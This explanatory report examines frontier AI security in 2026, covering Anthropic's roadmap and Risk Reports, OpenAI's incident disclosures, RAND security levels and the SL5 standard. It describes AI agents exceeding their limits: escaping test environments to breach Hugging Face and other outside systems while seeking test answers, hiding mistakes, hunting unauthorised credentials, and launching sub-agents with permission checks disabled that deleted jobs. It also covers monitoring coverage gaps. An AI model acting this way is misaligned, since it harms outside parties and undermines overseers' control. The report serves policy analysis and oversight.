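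The Risk Reports are the other place where readers might see whether this work is making a difference. In February, Anthropic described the scope of its ASL-3 security much as it had in May 2025, excluding sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

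The February report lists ten notable controls, which work in layers. A thief who tricks an employee into typing a password on a fake login page still lacks the employee's hardware key. If the thief steals a login token instead, sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, and privileged cloud logins expire every hour. Someone who gets past those defences needs a second employee to approve access to the weights. Limits on outgoing data slow any attempt to copy several terabytes, which gives the security team more time to notice.

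In April, Anthropic was less reassuring in a separate risk report on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but it said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models and that it would need to speed up its work on protections. The following month it put "Leveling up" ahead of the mock environment. The timing suggests a link, though Anthropic does not mention one in its log.

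A blog commentary on the second Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its security appendix. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. It also expected the job to get harder, for reasons that have little to do with its own effort:

- Its computing power is spread over more providers, some with weaker security than others.
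- Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers.
- Tighter customer checks and other restrictions make it harder to exploit a model through normal access, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

If that is right, Anthropic could finish everything on its list and still be further from its target than when it started.

The August report lists the same ten controls as the February report, though Anthropic may have strengthened them or made improvements it does not list. In February, Anthropic marked redacted text on one control, the rule that a second employee must approve access. In August, it withheld caveats on six controls without identifying them. The public cannot tell whether the controls had acquired more exceptions or Anthropic had become more open about exceptions that already existed.

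The August report also disclosed a lapse in access control. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said nobody had accessed the weights.

In a more serious fault, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. A later review of stored conversations found no worrying misuse. But Anthropic published its February report while the fault was still active, and it had to correct a rating it had given itself in that report, according to The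 Next Web.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring on balance, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, and had not expected the company to reveal them. He noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) had published a review of the first Risk Report's section on automated research.

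### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic wants to have central, comprehensive records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI models. It wants to use the same records to catch thieves, saboteurs and misbehaving models, and to determine whether anyone has manipulated a model's training.

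Anthropic's documents differ on how much it has to do by January. The roadmap's goal is "moving toward" an eyes-on-everything state, which the company could claim after almost any improvement, but in its policy Anthropic says it will "achieve" that state. A strict grader would use the policy's wording, and would also want to know which activities Anthropic considers critical and what share of them it records.

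The Risk Reports give a rough idea of the starting point. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's main coding tool produced, for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 actions a week. After further automatic filtering, a researcher read about 20 transcripts.

By the summer, Anthropic had several monitors with very different coverage. One covered all the extended reasoning from common agent tools, but its input included only what the model wrote, not the request. Another's input included both, but it checked only 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. Researchers were reviewing about 50 cases a week. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents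 and that there were simple ways to disable it.

One incident in the August report shows how missing records can limit an investigation. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record to check. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

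The roadmap log does not mention this incident or the others that Anthropic disclosed over the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, blames a "failure of operational security", along with problems in the models themselves, for incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. The post describes changes Anthropic had made over the previous month, but the roadmap log has no entries between 29 July and 19 October.

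## Gaps disclosed after an incident or a new capability finding

Anthropic publishes its roadmap grades and Risk Reports on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most of what outsiders learned about OpenAI's security in 2026 came from a series of posts the company published from July to December in response to events.

If Larkfield promises a security report every 30 June, anyone can notice when it misses one, and readers can compare each year's report with the last. But Larkfield can only report the gaps it knows about, and a break-in may expose others, so an individual report published after an event can reveal more. However, outsiders can't notice that such a report is missing if they have never heard of the incident.

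A company can find a gap in its security because a break-in shows that its defences were weaker than it thought, or because a new capability finding raises the level of security it needs, as happened for Larkfield in May. OpenAI had to report one break-in and one capability finding within three weeks.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models, which were working as agents that took actions on their own, got out of their isolated test environment. Looking for the answers to the test, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

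Hugging Face told the public first, on 16 July, about five days after the agents got in. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison, citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

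OpenAI went public two days after its alert, which is fast, and ten days after the break-in. But an internal team had seen agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the security response did not know how significant those observations were. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests. It published these facts itself on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and conceded that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response. Any rule that counts time from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident would have the same problem, because for weeks one part of OpenAI had seen something that the people in charge of responding had not understood.

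OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its original post on 28 and 29 July, and disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other outside services. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven bullet points. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends the updates, arguing that public reporting would have failed only if the companies had changed their claims silently. That seems right, and OpenAI mostly met this standard, though it removed a paragraph promising a technical report "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026) without saying so. The removal matters little because OpenAI published the report, but Anthropic keeps an archive of its old goals to preserve this sort of wording.

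*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside critique, had described this kind of gap before the breach. It argued that developers should give stronger protection to risky models used only internally, because these often lack safeguards and get little outside scrutiny. It also pointed out that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the requirement could fail to cover a dangerous internal model. The model behind the breach was internal, ran with reduced safeguards and was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks.

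### Astra and the August notice

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after giving the news to Axios for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was OpenAI's fastest disclosure in this period. It was also the easiest to make, since Astra had harmed nobody and OpenAI had no victim to consult. Warning that a forthcoming model is alarmingly capable can also help advertise it.

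Still, the notice led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and to extend monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". OpenAI ties its protections to its estimates of what a model can do. If those estimates are too low, its security target will be too low as well, and the company can believe it has no security gap when it has a large one. Brockman listed four priorities for OpenAI's own defence, including AI systems that continuously look for ways into its infrastructure, but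 gave no dates for any.

### What OpenAI admitted, paid and left unfinished

OpenAI's post of 18 August contains different kinds of evidence: admissions of weakness, and descriptions of what the repairs required and what still needed to be done.

The main gap admitted at first was incomplete monitoring of runs that used tools, which could seem minor on its own. Eight days later, OpenAI disclosed that its monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the breach. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. But even a much weaker monitor might have caught something.

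Straight after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring required roughly 20% extra computing power. These measures show that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but not how much safer it became, since a monitor can use a lot of computing power and still miss things.

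In its official post, OpenAI had written only that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter about the reason for the slowdown in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI said that "a significant number" of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, but did not say how many or what share of the total. The post does include response times, such as expecting staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. But the post sets no date for finishing any of the remaining work, so OpenAI cannot miss a deadline as Anthropic can.

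OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, apparently the one it had described two days earlier as still on hold. The public found out on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart, but did not publish a test that the run had to pass.

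OpenAI did publish results about Astra's behaviour. It used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's inclinations, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's defences would hold against a model that did try.

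### What OpenAI promised to publish

In the August 18 post, OpenAI promised several further publications and changes:

- **A technical report on the breach, "in the coming weeks".** OpenAI published it eight days later. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, released their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.
- **A blog post with more details of the monitoring system, undated.** The post that fits best is OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which came out on 29 October, ten weeks later.
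- **"Substantially more" about alignment research, "in the near future".** Some of this came within two weeks, in the posts of 26 August and 1 September. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) followed on 3 December.
- **Involvement of outside organisations, undated.** On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements.
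- **A revised Preparedness Framework, undated.** It was apparently still outstanding in early December, more than 15 weeks later.

OpenAI has a decent record of keeping its promises to explain what happened, but it has not yet published the item that would change its rules, a list of security controls for Critical models. Without that list, readers can learn a good deal about what OpenAI did to protect Astra but have no published standard to judge those measures by.

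### A disclosure process, and its first test

Fortune (2026) reported that by early September evidence had emerged of another incident, involving a different group of OpenAI's agents. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for reporting misbehaviour by its models and reported six cases.

Under the process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. Some delay is reasonable because an affected organisation may need time to fix a weakness before it becomes public. But the people with the most to lose may wait longest for disclosure, because OpenAI's firmest deadlines apply to incidents that mostly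 concern OpenAI.

The six cases included models that hid their mistakes, searched for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the previous six months. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed the October case much later, and poor detection would then account for a large part of the delay in disclosure.

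Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company lacked sufficient security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts put more weight on the lack of controls and think basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents. OpenAI's own findings partly support this view. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws in July, but OpenAI had also left the tests unmonitored and failed to act on what its staff saw in May.

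Within days of the new process starting, on 20 September, an agent in a training environment reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this publicly on 25 September, inside its six-day limit. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

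If the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare OpenAI's performance with a limit it had already published, and they can do so only because OpenAI also published the unflattering timings.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the isolation of its training and evaluation systems and tested them with its strongest models.

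OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the broadest account, covering a model's life from training to public release. OpenAI said it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relied mainly on isolation and monitoring. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI also said it now monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. By its own account, OpenAI had closed the monitoring gap within three months of admitting it.

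日本時事新聞 reports that the company can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or an automatic system. This figure is not directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, which were measured from the alert, and a person had seen that alert within minutes. The faster shutdown helps only if the order also comes promptly.

The published cases also don't show how common such incidents are. OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September. Many of these may be minor or repetitive, but readers have to trust the companies to pick out the ones that matter. At OpenAI, an internal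 safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

### Who disclosed first, and how long it took

The worst delay in telling an affected party involved the Australian government. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". On 28 July, between the breach and the notification, OpenAI had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face compromise. That may well have been accurate, but such a statement offers little comfort to the owner of a system that has suffered a smaller breach.

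In April, an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began offering the model to a limited set of organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treated the breach as public knowledge and called it perhaps the most significant of Anthropic's recent lapses. Anthropic appears to have described the same episode in its Risk Report of 14 August, about four months after the breach began. In March, Anthropic had also accidentally exposed information about the unreleased model and, separately, the source code of its Claude Code application. The company had little choice about disclosing those exposures because the material was already public.

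Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt to conceal their actions. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covered Meta's confirmation of a similar incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also mentioned Meta's disclosure. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had done much the same.

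| Event | Who disclosed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | About 5 days for Hugging Face; about 10 for OpenAI, or 2 from its own alert |
| Astra's possible Critical rating, August | OpenAI | 1 day |
| OpenAI agent online, 20 September | OpenAI | 5 days |
| OpenAI's six earlier cases | OpenAI | Up to about 11 months |
| Medicare portal, June | The government learned in September | About 3 months |
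| Mythos Preview access, April | Already public before Anthropic's August report | About 4 months to the account in that report |
| Claude models in outside systems | Anthropic | First notice 9 days after OpenAI's on Hugging Face |
| Meta's model in another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August | Within 6 weeks of OpenAI's notice |
| Google's models in three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September | Within 11 weeks of OpenAI's notice |

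The last three rows measure time from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, because a company's announcement date does not show how long it has known about an incident. Three rivals acknowledged similar events within weeks of OpenAI's admission, which suggests a connection. The admission may have prompted them to search their own records, or made their own cases less embarrassing to report.

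## How far published plans fall short of the target levels

Most of the security gaps that companies disclosed in 2026 became known after something had gone wrong. Readers can also look for gaps in advance by comparing a company's planned protection with the protection its next models will need.

### Level, time and coverage

A plan can fall short in level, time or coverage. The gap in level is the difference between the attackers a company can stop now and those it should be able to stop. The gap in time is the period between when a dangerous capability appears and when the protection it requires is in place. The gap in coverage is whatever the protection leaves out, such as a rented data centre, a training method or a group of employees.

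Larkfield, the invented firm, is at SL2 and needs SL3, so its gap in level is one step. If its model crossed the threshold on 15 May and its protections are due on 30 June, its gap in time is about six weeks. Suppose it then reaches SL3 at its own offices but keeps a spare copy of the weights with a cloud supplier at SL2. It has closed the first two gaps on paper, but a thief can still steal the supplier's copy.

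A company can also shrink a gap without improving its security. It can lower its target level, or redefine the capability so that it arrives later.

### Anthropic's plan beside its recommendation

Anthropic makes its gap in level unusually easy to see. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic sets out its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The parts that bear on security are roughly these:

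| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that it will not, probably backed by internal restrictions and monitoring |
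| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | "Moonshot" security projects, "eyes on everything", alignment checks, red-teaming and reviewed Risk Reports | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the industry-wide recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It does not say this in the two rows that call for SL4. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks and that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

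The gap is clearest in the row on new weapons, where Anthropic's plan is ASL-3 and the recommendation is SL4. In the row on automated research, Anthropic's plan is a list of projects with no security level. Anthropic could finish them all and still have its model weights stolen by a foreign state. It has rewritten both capability thresholds since version 3.0 in February, but its plans and the SL4 recommendations have not changed.

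Anthropic promises to act on the recommendations in some circumstances. If it has a model that can automate AI research, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, and again delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a situation in which competitors are close and their security is weak or unknown. Anthropic may well end up in that situation, because companies reveal so little about their security that strong evidence about a competitor would be hard to get.

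Anthropic's gap in coverage is widest for insiders. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic explains why in the changelog at the end of its policy but not on its web page. It says the main danger at that threshold is that large numbers of people get access to a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak more likely to cause this than theft, and says only a few employees might be able to steal the model.

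This argument is reasonable for novices and known weapons, but not for a model that automates research, because one employee who steals it for one government could do enormous damage. Anthropic seems to agree, since at that threshold it recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Its plan relies on "eyes on everything" to catch insiders, but in August its monitoring still did not cover all employees.

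Because Anthropic removes passages from the public roadmap, a reader who finds no plan for some protection can't conclude that the company has none.

### The gap in months

In its roadmap, Anthropic says its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, naming the moonshot projects, red-teaming, attack investigations, "eyes on everything", the policy roadmap and alignment audits. It does not name its broad hardening programme, "Leveling up across the board", which is due on 1 July 2027.

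If "early 2027" means the first quarter, the programme is due three to six months after the capability could arrive. It is six months from 1 January to 1 July, and three months from 31 March. The calculation depends on five assumptions:

1. **The capability arrives at the earliest time Anthropic calls plausible.** If it arrived in January 2028, the hardening would be six months early.
2. **The roadmap and the policy refer to the same capability.** They describe it in almost the same words, but the policy adds a more specific test for AI research.
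3. **Anthropic finishes on the due date.** It should complete many of the improvements earlier, so it would not be wholly unprepared in the meantime.
4. **The model needs protection as soon as it exists.** A thief can steal a model that Anthropic uses only internally.
5. **Finishing the programme brings Anthropic to SL4.** Anthropic's summary of the goal promises "major hardening" but names no RAND level.

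The fifth assumption is the weakest. Without it, three to six months is only the delay before Anthropic finishes its own programme, and nobody can calculate the gap to SL4 because Anthropic has given no date for reaching that level.

Some evidence about the first assumption comes from Anthropic, which said in August that its models could not yet replace its research staff. In one of its tests, models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic had already solved internally. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace the staff would score about 85%. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, so the scores are too uneven to predict when a model will reach 85%.

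Anthropic was also less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The February report had drawn on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. If a model crosses the threshold before Anthropic can tell, the actual gap will be longer than the published plans indicate.

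The definition of the threshold has also changed. Since July, Anthropic has counted it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

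Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI systems doing research restore it. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, yet the second test is not met. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The test makes sense as a warning of runaway progress, but less sense as a trigger for security measures, because a state with plenty of chips could steal the same model and greatly speed up its own research.

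Protecting model weights from states may take much longer than Anthropic's hardening programme. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, gave his personal view on the day it came out, 24 February 2026. He saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's weights from state-backed programmes within about two years unless the company paused AI development, possibly for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect was much the same. He did not think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on.

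Taken literally, Karnofsky's estimate puts that kind of security no earlier than late February 2028, at least 11 to 14 months after early 2027. He had inside knowledge of Anthropic's security work, but he was explaining why the company had dropped a promise to meet this standard, which gave him a reason to consider it unachievable. But the people working hardest for stronger security have arrived at similar dates.

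### Why buildings and chips set the pace

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft from March 2026. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, although contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

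The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in 10 families. A company that adopted all of them would not reach SL5, because the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare and leaves many other necessary controls for later versions.

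The wait is long partly because a company can't add all the required building protections to a finished data centre at short notice. The weights would sit in enclaves, which are small isolated zones inside a larger network with no outside connection. The facilities would follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their secrets, which require double-door entrances that stop one person following another in, and shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment.

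The design would also change how companies train models. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave, and any data over the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Developers that train across several sites might have to carry drives between them, perhaps once a day, and the task force accepts that such training may not be feasible.

Chip security takes just as long to improve. At SL5, an AI chip has to protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the computer it is plugged into or has physical access to the chip. Some of these protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company has to request them while the manufacturer is still settling the basic design.

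Spending more money or effort later may not make up for a late start on any of this. Software is different, and AI may soon speed up a lot of security programming. Stein-Perlman therefore suggested in 2025 that companies focus for now on work that AI won't accelerate much. This includes physical security, which Anthropic added to the hardening goal while building its own data centres, when such features are cheapest to include.

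The table sets three dates for stronger protection against the same possible arrival of automated research in the first quarter of 2027.

| Protection | Possible date | Months after early 2027 | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hardening programme | 1 July 2027 | 3 to 6 | Anthropic finishing on time |
| Security against state-backed programmes, on Karnofsky's estimate | Late February 2028 or after | At least 11 to 14 | No pause or similar measure |
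| SL5, on the task force's target | 2028 or 2029 | 9 to 36 | Developers having started on buildings and chips in 2026 |

The last row could be up to six months too optimistic if companies wait until they need SL5 before switching it on.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, AI research will be automated before SL5 is achieved. Yet the standard's main intended user is a company close to automating its research.

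### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how far its plans fall short of the target level, because it hasn't said which attackers its High controls should stop and doesn't appear to have named any controls for Critical models. It may be protecting Astra very well, but readers can't assume that it has controls it hasn't named, or that it lacks them.

The delay is a little easier to estimate because it concerns the standard itself. By early December, a published standard for Critical-rated models was three months late, counting from Astra's Critical rating on 1 September.

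OpenAI's strictest requirements for AI that improves itself would also start later than Anthropic's recommendation of SL4. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the Critical threshold at a superhuman AI researcher, or at several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. SL5 might become possible around then if preparations go well, but OpenAI has given no date for any comparable level of protection.

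OpenAI also has a gap in coverage, because some internal models may never go through the tests that would show they need more protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the example of variants made for a company's own safety research. A researcher might remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and use the result only within a small team. If nobody tests that variant against the thresholds, the company has no security target for it and so records no shortfall, even though the variant could be more dangerous than the public model if stolen. This could happen at any developer. The article recommends that companies keep an inventory of such models and screen all of them automatically.

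According to its own statements in 2025, Google DeepMind was two levels short of the SL4 it recommended for AI that can fully automate research. Stein-Perlman wrote that year that its framework set no date for reaching SL4, so it is unknown how long closing the gap would take.

### Where outsiders think developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), the most recent outside estimate and a fairly generous one, put frontier AI companies broadly at SL3, based on public documents and reported incidents. It also found some SL4 measures at Anthropic. For example, Anthropic allows only approved software to run and limits outgoing data, although it enforces the data limits through its network, while SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

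The same article describes Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 as signs of "a low baseline security posture", which seems inconsistent with SL3. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it aims to stop, so it may be near SL3 against outside criminals but below SL3 against its own staff.

Stein-Perlman's 2025 estimates were lower. He put OpenAI and Google DeepMind at SL2 or slightly above, based on the companies' published standards and claims. Companies may have improved since then, or the two authors may have judged similar evidence differently. If developers are between SL2 and SL3, SL4 is one or two levels away.

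The Institute for Security and Technology worked with security staff from AI companies, so it probably had better information. It concluded that current best practice does not reach SL5, but it did not grade individual companies.

None of these estimates is based on a test of a company's defences. A realistic test of SL4 would need the staff of a state hacking group and a state's power to intercept communications, which no private tester can legally use. If a smaller team fails to get in, the company has only shown that it can stop that team. Years without a known theft don't prove that a company has reached a level either, though a break-in can prove that it falls short.

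### SL4 or SL5

The size of each gap also depends on the target level, and people disagree about whether a model that automates AI research needs SL4 or SL5.

RAND's definitions suggest SL5 for a model that could do the work of a whole research company, because SL5 is the only level meant to protect against the few operations that the top states care about most. Such a model would be an obvious target for one of those operations, and the task force assumes it would be one.

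Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that no group, including one backed by a top-tier state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It says this would likely require security at about SL4, but SL4 by definition does not cover such a state's best efforts. Anthropic partly resolves this conflict by saying that developers need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety agreement. SL4 might be enough if the strongest states joined such an agreement, but otherwise Anthropic's stated aim seems to require SL5.

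Stein-Perlman considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for such models. He argues that if a rival can steal the model immediately, the developer can't take time over safety without the rival overtaking it. He accepts that SL5 would be expensive, slow a company down and put it at a disadvantage if it acted alone. He thinks companies don't need SL5 yet, but wants them to prepare so they can adopt it quickly.

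The case for SL4 is mostly practical. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that demanding the most secure design possible, regardless of its cost or how people would work under it, will lead to further inertia. It proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and protecting them against at least the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Karnofsky is no longer sure that protecting weights is the best use of a security team's effort, now that he better understands how hard it is to protect them against the strongest attackers.

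Mowshowitz welcomed the mention of SL4 in February, along with the recommendation to guard against insiders up to the chief executive. By August he was more worried about current security. He thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and he objected that Anthropic was still protecting its weights only to ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by nation states.

The two camps disagree less about what to do next, because SL5 includes everything in SL4 and a company has to do the SL4 work either way. The choice between SL4 and SL5 matters most for buildings and chips, where a company that plans only for SL4 in 2026 may be unable to move up to SL5 in 2028.

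## What security progress reports have done in other industries

Anthropic's roadmap began in February 2026 and OpenAI's series of posts in July, so neither has run long enough to show how such plans usually turn out. Older examples exist outside AI. US government agencies have kept dated lists of their own security weaknesses since 2001, and several software companies have published security plans for their customers.

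### The plan of action and milestones

A plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists an organisation's known security weaknesses and says who will fix each one, by when and with what money. In *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones*, Daniels (2001), who ran the White House budget office, asked every US federal agency for a POA&M by 31 October 2001 and quarterly updates afterwards. Agencies had to say whether each fix needed new funding.

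Federal law now requires these plans. Cloud companies that sell to the government also keep them under an approval programme called FedRAMP, which gives the companies 30 days from discovery to fix a critical or high risk, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

The table shows a possible late-April entry for Larkfield, the invented firm that needs an insider-threat programme by 30 June. The headings come from the *RMA POAM Template*, a blank US Department of Agriculture form.

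| Heading | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | No programme to detect employees who misuse their access to model weights |
| Responsible office | Head of security |
| Resource estimate | $900,000, moved from another budget |
| Scheduled completion date | 30 June |
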